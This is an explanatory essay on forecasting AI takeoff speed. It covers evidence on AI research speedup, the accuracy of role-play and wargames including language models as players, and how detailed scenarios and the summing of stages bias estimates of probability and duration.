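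Between the two surveys, the speedup above normal rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. But the first figure is a median among heavy users and the second is a geometric mean, so they aren't strictly comparable. The doubling time is also sensitive to the small starting number. If the true speed in autumn 2025 had been 1.5 times normal, or 0.5 above normal, the doubling time would be 2.7 months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened their estimate to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview, the model in the second survey, was better than the long-term trend predicted.

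Redwood's figures imply slower growth. A rise from 1.4 to 1.6 over about three months means the excess over normal speed doubles roughly every five months. Kokotajlo's forecast also uses five months, but this isn't independent support, because he was partly deferring to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood.

None of these numbers measures how much AI speeds up overall progress. If half of a researcher's time goes to coding and AI makes that half four times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.6 times as fast, and waiting for chips may reduce the gain further. Lifland and Kokotajlo made this point about an earlier survey in which Anthropic staff reported coding twice as fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought overall progress had sped up by much less. By August, however, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution was no longer negligible, so they had stopped treating current progress as the work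 of humans alone.

Time horizons are a less direct measure, because nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers. Lifland and Kokotajlo warned in February that the measurements would become harder as AI improved. Time horizons also depend on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will complete half of the software tasks that are easy to check, need few new ideas and would take people years or even decades. If AI has to succeed 90 per cent of the time, the author expects the figure to be hours or days. One system could therefore have a time horizon of a decade on one test and a day on another, and AI research includes both kinds of work.

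A newer test measures research taste, which drives the last stage of the AI Futures Model. Halstead reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matches expert humans. This result is more relevant to takeoff than a coding score, and if it holds up, it is a reason to expect AI to take over research sooner. But the test uses tasks whose answers can be verified. Much of a good researcher's skill lies in choosing questions whose value won't be clear for months, which a short test can't easily measure.

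Rob Wiblin, who hosts an interview podcast, reviewed the evidence of acceleration in 2026 and found it impressive but less decisive than it first looked, partly because AI still struggles with complicated real-world tasks. Even a reliable measure of how fast researchers work would not show whether research is producing results faster. Suppose a company used to halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every eight months. If AI makes its research 1.5 times as fast and new ideas are no harder to find, the next halving should take a little over five months. If it still takes eight with the same staff and chips, AI's help has only made up for the growing difficulty of the work. In a takeoff, each halving would have to take less time than the last, so forecasters need a series of measured halving times as well as reports of how much faster people feel they are working.

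## How well role-play and wargames predict in other fields

The designers of Intelligence Rising defended the game by citing role-play experiments. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, ran several of these, building on earlier experiments by J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School. The experiments are good evidence that role-play can predict what people in a conflict will decide, but they didn't test whether it can predict how fast a technology develops, which is the main thing a takeoff forecast has to get right.

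### Acting out eight conflicts

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting the outcomes of six real conflicts. For one of them, a nurses' strike over pay, groups of five students played two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Each student read a single role, then a description of the dispute, and the group bargained for up to an hour. The students then chose the option on a short list that matched their group's decision. Other students read the same material and used their own judgement to pick the most likely option. Green also emailed the material to game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, and asked for their predictions.

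Across the six conflicts, the role-players were right on average 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the unaided students 28 per cent. Random guessing would have scored 27 per cent.

Some commentators thought game theorists might forecast other kinds of conflict better. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three conflicts of the kinds game theorists had written about and dropped one of the original six. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for these eight conflicts.

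| Conflict | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seeking state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
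| Iraq and Syria over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players did better than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally accurate, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. Green asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how often they expected each group to be right, and their median answers were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-players. Experience didn't help the game theorists. Those with less than five years in the field were right 38 per cent of the time, and the rest were right 29 per cent of the time.

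Combining several groups' decisions improved the forecasts further. The decision most role-play groups reached was correct in seven of the eight conflicts. In the eighth, the artists' protest, most groups still reached a decision similar to the real one.

Imagining the other side's position improves predictions much less than acting it out. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong asked people to think through how each party to a conflict would see the situation before predicting its decision. Across nine conflicts, 27 naval postgraduate students were right 31 per cent of the time and 103 undergraduates 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for chance. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time. This is a reason to prefer a game to a written scenario for predicting how governments in an AI race would respond to one another, because a scenario's writers have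 to imagine those responses.

Like role-play, structured analogies predict better than plain judgement, and they need no groups of actors. Forecasters using this method systematically compare a conflict with similar past ones. In the tests reported in Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, they were right 45 per cent of the time.

### Doubts about the experiments

Nearly all of this evidence comes from two collaborators, Green and Armstrong. In 2005, Green could find no one else's comparisons of reasonable alternative methods. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) defended the first study against its critics, but Armstrong had supplied much of that study's data. He had also told Green, with the journal editor's permission, that the journal would accept the study if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' concerns.

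Some reviewers objected that Green had too few participants, and one objected that his procedures varied, for example in how much time he allowed. Armstrong rejected both criticisms, and also considered whether the experimenters might have influenced participants and whether six conflicts were enough. He argued that several of the study's biases favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered and whose names would appear in print, whereas many of the students took part only because they were in class that day. He also wanted the study repeated by someone who expected game theory to win, which would be more useful than another replication by Green or Armstrong.

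The conflict they dropped concerned a drug company's board deciding what to do about a dangerous product. All the players were board members, and nobody represented the consumers. The game theorists were right 84 per cent of the time and the role-players 76 per cent. Armstrong left this conflict out because he had already argued that role-play works best when opposing parties interact. That is a fair reason, but the exclusion also removed the only conflict in which the game theorists had done better.

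If he is right about interaction, the experiments give more support to Intelligence Rising and the AI 2027 exercise, which have opposing teams, than to RAND's crisis exercises. Those have no opposing teams, so they are closer to the drug company's board meeting.

Hindsight is a more serious problem when applying these results to the future. The researchers compiled the lists of options for six of the eight conflicts after they had ended. Even a careful researcher who knows the outcome may mention the facts that led to it and leave out others. A designer of an AI game doesn't know which facts will matter. Green wanted more tests on conflicts that were still unresolved.

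### From decisions to months

Predicting a whole takeoff is harder than predicting one decision, because players have to get a series of decisions right. A takeoff game might contain five important decisions in a row, such as whether to inspect a company and whether to accept a treaty. If players have a 62 per cent chance of getting each one right, they have only a 9 per cent chance of getting all five. If several groups played each decision and their most common answer were right seven times in eight, the chance would rise to 51 per cent. Organisers of AI games rarely run several groups from identical conditions, so they mostly don't get this benefit.

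The players in Green's studies also knew more about the subject than their lack of expertise suggests. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post about the debate, summarises the psychologist George Wright's hypothesis that role-play makes people draw on their own experience of conflicts, which they don't otherwise recognise as relevant. This is plausible for a pay dispute, since almost everyone has argued about money or fairness, and for parts of an AI game, such as a chief executive's reluctance to let a rival go first. But nobody has experience of AI taking over AI research, so playing a laboratory director can't remind someone how much faster the research would go.

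Bargaining has little effect on some quantities in a takeoff forecast. If a new training method needs 40 experiments and the company's chips can run ten a month, the experiments take four months however the players bargain. A game may be a good way to predict whether the players would buy more chips or steal a rival's results, but an engineer would still have to work out how much time either action would save.

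A forecast can combine the decisions players make in an exercise with a separate calculation of what those decisions would do. If 12 of 20 groups agree to a pause, and the calculation shows that a pause would delay superintelligence by five months, the average delay across all 20 groups is three months. That average is wrong if the five-month figure is wrong. The 12 groups may also have agreed because the organisers gave them a one-year takeoff, and they might have refused under a slower one.

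### The Pacific and Vietnam

Two series of American wargames are reputed to have predicted wars. In one, officers at the US Naval War College repeatedly played out a naval war against Japan between the world wars. Chester Nimitz, who had studied there and later commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the games had covered the war so thoroughly that only Japan's suicide air attacks surprised him.

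Nimitz was praising the range of the games rather than any single forecast. Officers who play a war in enough different ways will probably play something like the real one, but they can't tell beforehand which game that is. The games were useful because commanders had already practised responding to many of the possibilities.

The naval games also affected expectations about pace. Early American plans included a rapid voyage across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines, and repeated play helped officers see why a slower advance from base to base might be necessary. The games could give a reasonable estimate of how many weeks a plan would take because their designers knew how fast ships sailed, how much fuel they burned and roughly what damage guns could do. The designers of a takeoff game have no equivalent measurements for AI systems that don't exist yet.

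The Sigma games on Vietnam were closer to today's policy exercises. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ran two in 1964, and senior officials took part in the second. The teams playing North Vietnam kept supporting the war in the South despite American pressure, including bombing. The United States began a sustained bombing campaign in 1965, and the real government in Hanoi didn't give in either.

This was a good warning about an opponent's will to fight, the sort of thing Green's experiments suggest role-play can reveal. But it comes from only one conflict, and from games in which Americans played the North Vietnamese and the controllers decided how much damage the bombing did. People also remember the Sigma games because of what happened later, as with Kokotajlo's 2021 essay.

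Officials didn't act on the Sigma warning, and businesses can make the same mistake. Green recounts that executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played their competitors before a change in the market but ignored the result because the behaviour was so different from what they expected. A manager later told Green that the role-play had been right, and that the company had learned this "to our cost". Surprising results from AI games may deserve more attention than ones that confirm what the players already believed.

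### Language models as players

Researchers have begun replacing human players with large language models, partly because organisers can seldom gather enough experts to repeat a game. When the US military earlier tried using computer models instead of people, play became more "rational" but led to more use of nuclear weapons, according to research cited in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024).

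Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a fictional crisis near Taiwan in which an American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels. In the first move, each team advises the president on how to respond and when to use a new AI weapon. By the second move, the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The teams could recommend any of 21 actions over the two moves.

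The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training, and whether China then tried to escalate or to preserve the status quo. China's behaviour changed what the experts recommended, but accuracy and training had no detectable effect. Three OpenAI models then played the same game separately, each writing the whole discussion of a six-person team. The researchers ran 80 simulated games for each set-up.

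For 16 of the 21 actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for the newer GPT-4o. With 48 human teams, the figure for an action that half of them chose has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the comparison may have missed some real differences.

The models also differed from people. Their imaginary teams hardly disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "a farcical harmony", and a team of pacifists behaved no differently, statistically, from a team of aggressive sociopaths. In Hogan and Brennen's simulation, by contrast, war was far more common between two hawks than between two doves. So whether a model responds to a character's temperament seems to depend on the model and the set-up. If a model doesn't respond, swapping a cautious president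 for a reckless one won't show whether the president's caution would slow AI down.

Those three models are now old. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer ones, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, with graduate students in four simulations. Three simulations covered international tensions over Taiwan, the Middle East and the Arctic, and the fourth covered a wildfire in the United States. The players chose economic, security and political actions from lists.

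In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Each list had three to six options, so choosing at random would match the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models were predicting the students' choices little better than chance. The wildfire simulation had the highest agreement but no second round, so its absence may explain part of the fall.

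The human data are also limited, because the number of decisions suggests that only one group of students played each country or organisation. Another group might have disagreed with the first as often as the models did. Even so, these results are a poor basis for replacing people with models in a takeoff game, which may last five rounds or more.

### A thousand runs of one model

Automated games do let a designer repeat an open-ended exercise as often as they like. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes the system behind Hogan and Brennen's simulation. In-Q-Tel, a technology investor for American intelligence agencies, built it and has developed games for it with the CIA. Language models can play allies or opponents, introduce new events and judge the results of actions nobody planned for. The system can also run a whole game without people.

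A designer could use it to play the same opening 500 times with a one-year takeoff and 500 times with a ten-year one. The designer could also vary the leaders' temperaments or the reliability of treaty inspections by changing a few lines of text. This would be an easy way to find out which assumptions an outcome is sensitive to, and therefore which are worth testing with people.

A thousand runs of the same model would share its biases, so they wouldn't be a thousand independent opinions. Suppose real leaders would agree to a pause 40 per cent of the time, but the model's simulations end in agreement 70 per cent of the time because of how its developer trained it. Ten runs would give an estimate of about 70 per cent, give or take 28 points. A thousand runs would narrow the margin to 3 points, but the estimate would still be about 70 per cent.

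Statisticians have a formula for the similar problem of people who share their sources. If every pair among *n* answers has a correlation of *r*, the average contains as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent answers. With a thousand answers and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about ten.

Models do have consistent habits of this sort. Brennan and colleagues found that a small model from the French company Mistral often favoured negotiation even when told to play a character who wouldn't. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in tournaments of a simple cooperation game, in which Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when doing so led to heavy losses. Newer versions behaved in strikingly similar ways in simulated nuclear crises. The same takeoff game could therefore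 end in a race when played by one company's model and in a pause when played by another's.

Using several models helps, but less than you might expect from how many there are, because they can behave alike. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which eight model-run countries responded to one another over 14 simulated days. Every model tested became more aggressive early on, and none became less so over the course of a game. Solopova and colleagues found that their six models agreed with one another slightly more than with people, perhaps because they were trained in similar ways.

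Automated players are hard to test fairly on historical crises, because a language model has probably read how many of them ended. This problem applies to the collection of 496 crises that Brennan and colleagues have connected to Snow Globe. Green excluded participants who correctly identified a conflict, but nobody can reliably screen a model trained on much of the internet in this way. A fair test would use decisions made after the model's training ended.

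These experiments varied weapons, opponents, temperaments and models, but none varied the assumed speed of AI progress. The same methods would work for that too.

### Testing an AI exercise

A proper test would separate three effects that AI exercises usually mix together: that of the assumed pace, that of the facilitator, and that of play on what people believe. The facilitators in the 43-game study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues had also helped design the game, so the test should use facilitators who had no part in designing the exercise.

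Six such facilitators could each run eight sessions of ten players, making 48 sessions, the same as the number of expert teams that Lamparth and colleagues recruited. The briefing would give a takeoff of one year in four of each facilitator's sessions and ten years in the other four. Everything else in the opening would be the same. The organisers would assign players and speeds at random, so that neither the keenest players nor the best facilitators ended up mostly with one speed.

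The number of sessions matters more than the number of players, because players in the same session influence one another. With 24 sessions at each speed, the organisers would very probably notice if 70 per cent of groups agreed to a pause in the fast version and only 30 per cent in the slow one. They would probably miss a difference of ten percentage points, which would take almost 400 sessions at each speed to detect reliably. Automated runs could help them decide beforehand which differences to look for.

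Before the first session, each facilitator would write down how many months of delay to allow for each of the same ten actions, such as a chip blockade or the theft of a model. If one allowed two months for a blockade and another nine, readers would know how much the delay depended on who ran the game. During play, a second person could judge a sample of the same actions without knowing the facilitator's rulings.

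Players would record their forecasts privately before the briefing and after the game, using fixed definitions of the start and end of takeoff. They would answer a conditional question, as in Lifland and Griffin's workshop: if AI took over AI research in 2030, when would superintelligence follow? Another group would read the briefing but not play. The next table shows how the organisers might interpret invented results in which everyone's median estimate started at four years.

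| After the one-year game | After the ten-year game | After only reading the one-year briefing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 years | 4 years | Playing makes people adopt the pace they were given |
| 2 years | 6 years | 2 years | The briefing is persuasive, and play adds nothing |
| 6 years | 6 years | 4 years | Play reveals obstacles that players hadn't considered |
| 4 years | 4 years | 4 years | The exercise doesn't change beliefs about pace |

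The organisers would need a second reading group for the ten-year briefing. They would also need written reasons from everyone, because the same result could have different causes. In the third row, players might have noticed that new power stations take years to build, or they might only have seen every facilitator rule in favour of delay. Psychologists' experiments on imagined events give some reason to expect the result in the first or second row. Asking the questions again three months later would show whether the change lasted.

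The same players could also take part in a test like Green's. They would act out a few real decisions about AI due within a year, such as whether two governments would sign a particular agreement, and choose from options the organisers had published in advance. Forecasters who hadn't played would answer the same questions. Within a year, the organisers would know whether acting out AI politics predicts decisions as well as acting out a nurses' strike did. If it does, forecasters would have good reason to use players' choices about pauses and sabotage in their takeoff models, while estimating the speed of AI research some other way.

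## How detailed stories distort estimates of speed and probability

The detail in a scenario or game about AI takeoff can change how likely people think a takeoff is and how fast they expect it to be. Suppose a story has six steps, and each is 80 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each plausible, and may finish believing that the whole story will probably happen.

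The 26 per cent is the chance that the whole story comes true, not the chance that superintelligence arrives by the date in the story. If superintelligence still had a 30 per cent chance of arriving by that date when the story didn't come true, its overall chance would be 48 per cent. The multiplication is therefore a good reason to doubt a particular history of takeoff, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI will develop quickly.

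### Stories that seem likelier than their endings

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, and had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85 per cent chose the second answer. Tversky and Kahneman think the students judged how well each description fitted Linda instead of how probable it was.

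Doctors made the same mistake about patients. When asked about a woman with a blood clot in her lungs, they tended to rank partial paralysis together with shortness of breath as more likely than partial paralysis alone. Shortness of breath, unlike paralysis, is typical of the condition, so the pair sounds more like a real case. Across five such problems, doctors made this mistake 91 per cent of the time on average.

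Tversky and Kahneman ran their most relevant experiment for AI scenarios at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. Students likewise rated a California earthquake that caused a deadly flood as more likely than an equally deadly flood anywhere in North America.

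The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group of forecasters saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion. But a forecaster who had never thought of Poland may have learned from the longer version one way that relations might break down, and could reasonably have raised her estimate. In that case, the group that read the shorter version gave too low a figure. Likewise, a reader who expects a faster takeoff after finishing *AI 2027* may have learned about a feedback loop she had overlooked, or may just find a detailed story easier to believe.

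### Imagining an event

Imagining an outcome can be enough to make people think it more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than students who imagined Ford winning did. Having some students also explain the imagined result made no difference. Carroll concluded that the event seemed more likely because it had become easier to picture.

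In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of its season record did not differ. Carroll didn't ask about durations, but the length of a takeoff is a number, like a season's record. Spending an afternoon imagining a one-year takeoff might therefore make people take the possibility more seriously without changing how many years they predict.

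### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Consultants who run scenario exercises for businesses claim that the exercises reduce overconfidence by making clients think of ways they could be wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether imagining several futures would make experts better forecasters. His two-decade study recruited 284 people, according to *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. Cato Unbound reports that they included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and that they made about 28,000 predictions.

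Econlib (2006) describes an exercise in which Tetlock asked his experts to imagine ways Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. Beforehand, their probabilities for the possible outcomes totalled about 100 per cent. Afterwards, every outcome seemed more likely to them, and the average total for Canada was 158 per cent. Tetlock's explanation was that each story about a province leaving is vivid and plausible, and it becomes "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

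Breaking one outcome into several routes, which psychologists call unpacking, can have the same effect. For example, a forecaster might give a one-year takeoff a 10 per cent chance. If she then considers three routes to it, she might give 8 per cent to a breakthrough in automated research, 6 per cent to a government crash programme and 5 per cent to a sudden glut of chips. If the routes don't overlap, her total is now 19 per cent, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

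In a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that the exercise affected experts more than well-informed people from other fields. It also had more effect when the scenario involved change, and more detailed scenarios caused more inflation. Tetlock divides forecasters into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, and foxes, who combine many ideas and doubt all of them. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but the scenarios affected them more, and affected foxes who specialised in the topic most of all.

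People who attend AI takeoff exercises probably resemble this last group. Many know the subject well and are willing to consider strange futures, and the scenarios they play involve enormous change. But a hedgehog's resistance isn't necessarily better judgement. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow found that experts committed to a theory were more likely to reject suggestions that history had nearly gone another way. Someone sure that technology always spreads slowly might dismiss a fast takeoff for the same reason.

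When the experts learned that their probabilities were inconsistent, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had reached during the exercise. The next table uses invented estimates, which also total 158 per cent, to show how this could affect a forecaster.

| Length of takeoff | Before the exercise | After it | Scaled back to 100% |
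|---|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| One to five years | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| Over five years, or never | 60% | 78% | 49% |

Scaling the numbers corrects the total in the last column, apart from rounding, but doesn't correct for the extra attention the fast scenario received. The chance of a takeoff within a year is still two and a half times its original value.

Tetlock's experts also raised their estimates for events that didn't happen, which made those forecasts less accurate. LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited. The sample is small, covering one country that stayed together and one economy. If an upheaval the experts imagined had happened, raising their estimates would have made their forecasts more accurate.

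### Adding up the stages of a takeoff

Writers who give every stage of a takeoff its most likely length underestimate the total time, because they leave out the long tail of possible delays. The error grows with the number of stages and the length of that tail.

Suppose a takeoff has four consecutive stages whose lengths are independent, so a delay in one doesn't change the odds of a delay in another. The length of each stage follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a median of 6 months and a log standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of the time, a stage lasts between 2.2 and 16.3 months. Its most likely length is 6 ÷ *e*, or 2.2 months, and its mean is 6 × √*e*, or 9.9 months.

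| How the forecaster gets a total | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Add the four most likely lengths | About 9 months |
| Add the four medians | 24 months |
| Find the median of the total | About 33 months |
| Add the four means | About 40 months |

Adding the most likely length of each stage gives a takeoff of nine months, nearly four times faster than the true median of about 33 months. Under the writer's assumptions, the chance of finishing that quickly is less than 1 per cent. Adding the medians gives 24 months, which is closer but still too short, because a late stage can add far more time than an early one saves. The chance of finishing within 24 months is about 30 per cent.

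The *AI 2027* takeoff calculation avoided this error by simulating the whole sequence. Anyone can do the same by estimating a range for how long each stage will take, drawing a length at random from each range, adding the lengths, and repeating this several thousand times.

Correlation between the stages changes the result. If chips are scarce throughout a takeoff, for instance, every stage will probably be slow. In the extreme case, where all four stages have the same length, the mean total stays at about 40 months, but the median falls from 33 months to 24 because one slow stage can no longer delay an otherwise quick takeoff. The chance of finishing within nine months rises from less than 1 per cent to 16 per cent, and the chance of taking more than ten years rises from about 2 per cent to 5 per cent.

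Partly correlated stages would give a median between 24 and 33 months. Stages can also offset one another, for example if a company stockpiles chips during one delay and uses them to speed up the next stage. This would make both very short and very long takeoffs less likely. The same four estimates can therefore imply rather different chances of an extremely fast takeoff, so a forecaster needs to say what she thinks causes the delays.

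### Stories that are too slow

A writer can make the opposite mistake by leaving out things that would speed up development, such as competition. Suppose three companies work independently on the same stage, and each would take a median of 6 months. The median time until the first of them finishes is only about 2.6 months. A writer who follows one company closely can miss this speedup, though it shrinks if all three face the same obstacle. Companies may also work on two stages at once, and adding the stages' lengths then overstates the total time.

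Another mistake is to assume that people will keep working as they do now. In a story set during takeoff, a company might spend a year hiring and training 500 engineers, as it would today. If AI could do the engineers' work, the company could start 500 copies of it in an afternoon. One reader of *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argued that past patterns based on human inputs should become less reliable as AI approaches general competence. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it doesn't show how much faster the work would go. But it does mean that slow scenarios, like fast ones, can depend on doubtful assumptions.

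Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios lead people to favour an outcome reached by a sequence of likely steps over an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. If ten accelerators each have an independent 5 per cent chance of appearing, a sceptic could reasonably dismiss any one of them, yet there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one appears. The same arithmetic applies to ten unlikely obstacles, so it isn't a reason to expect either a fast or a slow takeoff.

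Slow stories also combine several events. A scenario in which data runs short, investors lose interest, a regulator blocks new data centres and no rival finds a better method comes true only if all four things happen. Each added detail makes the slowdown easier to picture but the complete story less likely.

### The case for writing detailed scenarios

The AI Futures Project acknowledges several of these problems but still recommends writing detailed scenarios. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which the project published while working on the plan that became *AI 2040*, argues that many proposals fail when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they help. The story doesn't have to be probable for this test to work. If a treaty collapses in a story with a 2 per cent chance of happening, the writers have still found a weakness they can look for in other futures. The Centre for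 Future Generations likewise chose its five scenarios partly to provoke thought, not just for their plausibility.

The AI Futures Project's best example comes from its own work. The team wanted the United States and China to pause development before either had a superhuman coder. When they wrote out the steps in order, they noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, which changed what they wanted governments to do first. A list of recommendations could have included both the pause and the verification without anyone noticing that the verification had to come years before the pause.

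Writing a detailed story also makes people follow an idea further than they usually would. Retraining displaced workers seems less sensible once a writer has to name the jobs they would move to and say how soon AI could do those as well. "Beat China" is incomplete as a goal unless it includes what the United States would do during a one-year lead. The team suggests asking at every step what happens next, and whether each government or company has a reason to behave differently. One reader replied that leaders often act on impulse, so a story in which everyone follows their incentives may be less realistic.

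Without a detailed scenario, people often rely on a hunch that nobody has examined. An official may believe that takeoff will last ten years, that AI will do nearly all AI research from the first year, and that research will then go 25 times as fast. Each belief sounds reasonable alone. But if she wrote out the ten years, she would have to fill them with up to 250 years' worth of research at today's pace, or decide what was slowing it down. Either way, she would learn more about her own view than she could from the ten-year figure alone.

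The AI Futures Project admits that a writer can become more confident while still confused about parts of the story, and that people may think a future more likely because they have imagined it in detail. It says anchoring on one scenario may be the biggest risk. It also believes that scenarios reduce confusion more than abstract arguments do, but offers no experiment to support this. Tetlock's results are a reason for caution, although he tested whether scenarios improved forecasts, not whether they helped people find mistakes in a plan.

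A scenario's pace can also determine whether a policy appears to work. The AI Futures Project argues that making AI companies liable for harm does little in *AI 2027*, where the leading American company has a dangerous system and a Chinese rival is two months behind. In a ten-year takeoff, courts could hear cases and insurers could raise premiums before anyone built such a system. A policy that fails in one scenario may work at a different speed, so its supporters should test it at several.

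### What helps

The simplest precaution is to record probabilities before an exercise. Tetlock could show that scenarios inflated his experts' estimates only because he had their earlier ones. A written record matters because, as LeCompte notes, experts tend to remember their past forecasts as more accurate than they were. The earlier numbers may be wrong, but having them lets participants ask what they learned that justifies the change.

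Rival scenarios help people avoid relying on the first story they read. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) explains that planners who use a single scenario are more likely to anchor, basing all later estimates on an initial one. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends testing strategies against several plausible futures because neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions. The AI Futures Project has offered $2,500 for high-quality alternatives to *AI 2027*. But rival scenarios can still inflate probabilities. Tetlock's experts had imagined many alternatives when the probabilities they gave totalled 158 per cent.

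Participants should therefore divide the possibilities into outcomes that don't overlap, including one in which takeoff never happens, and make their probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Some experimental evidence supports training people to do this. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a training module of less than an hour during four years of forecasting tournaments. The module improved forecasters' Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between a probability and what happened, by 6 to 11 per cent. Collins explains in *Better forecasting* that some forecasters learned probabilistic reasoning and others learned to develop scenarios, which included making all the options add up to 100 per cent and considering best and worst cases. We can't credit the improvement to any one of these rules. The tournaments also covered geopolitical questions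 that organisers could score, whereas it may take decades to learn whether a takeoff forecast was right.

Changing the wording of a question can prevent many conjunction errors. According to Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a long-time critic of Kahneman and Tversky's work, argues that some biases disappear when people think in frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman's own experiments partly support him. When they asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave the second group a higher figure. That share fell to 25 per cent when the question was about 100 men, and to 11 per cent when students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

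An organiser could ask about takeoff in the same way. Players would imagine 100 futures in which AI takes over AI research in 2030, then estimate in how many superintelligence arrives within a year, in how many China steals the leading model, and in how many both happen. A player who wrote 10, 40 and 15 could see at once that the last number was impossible because it was larger than the first.
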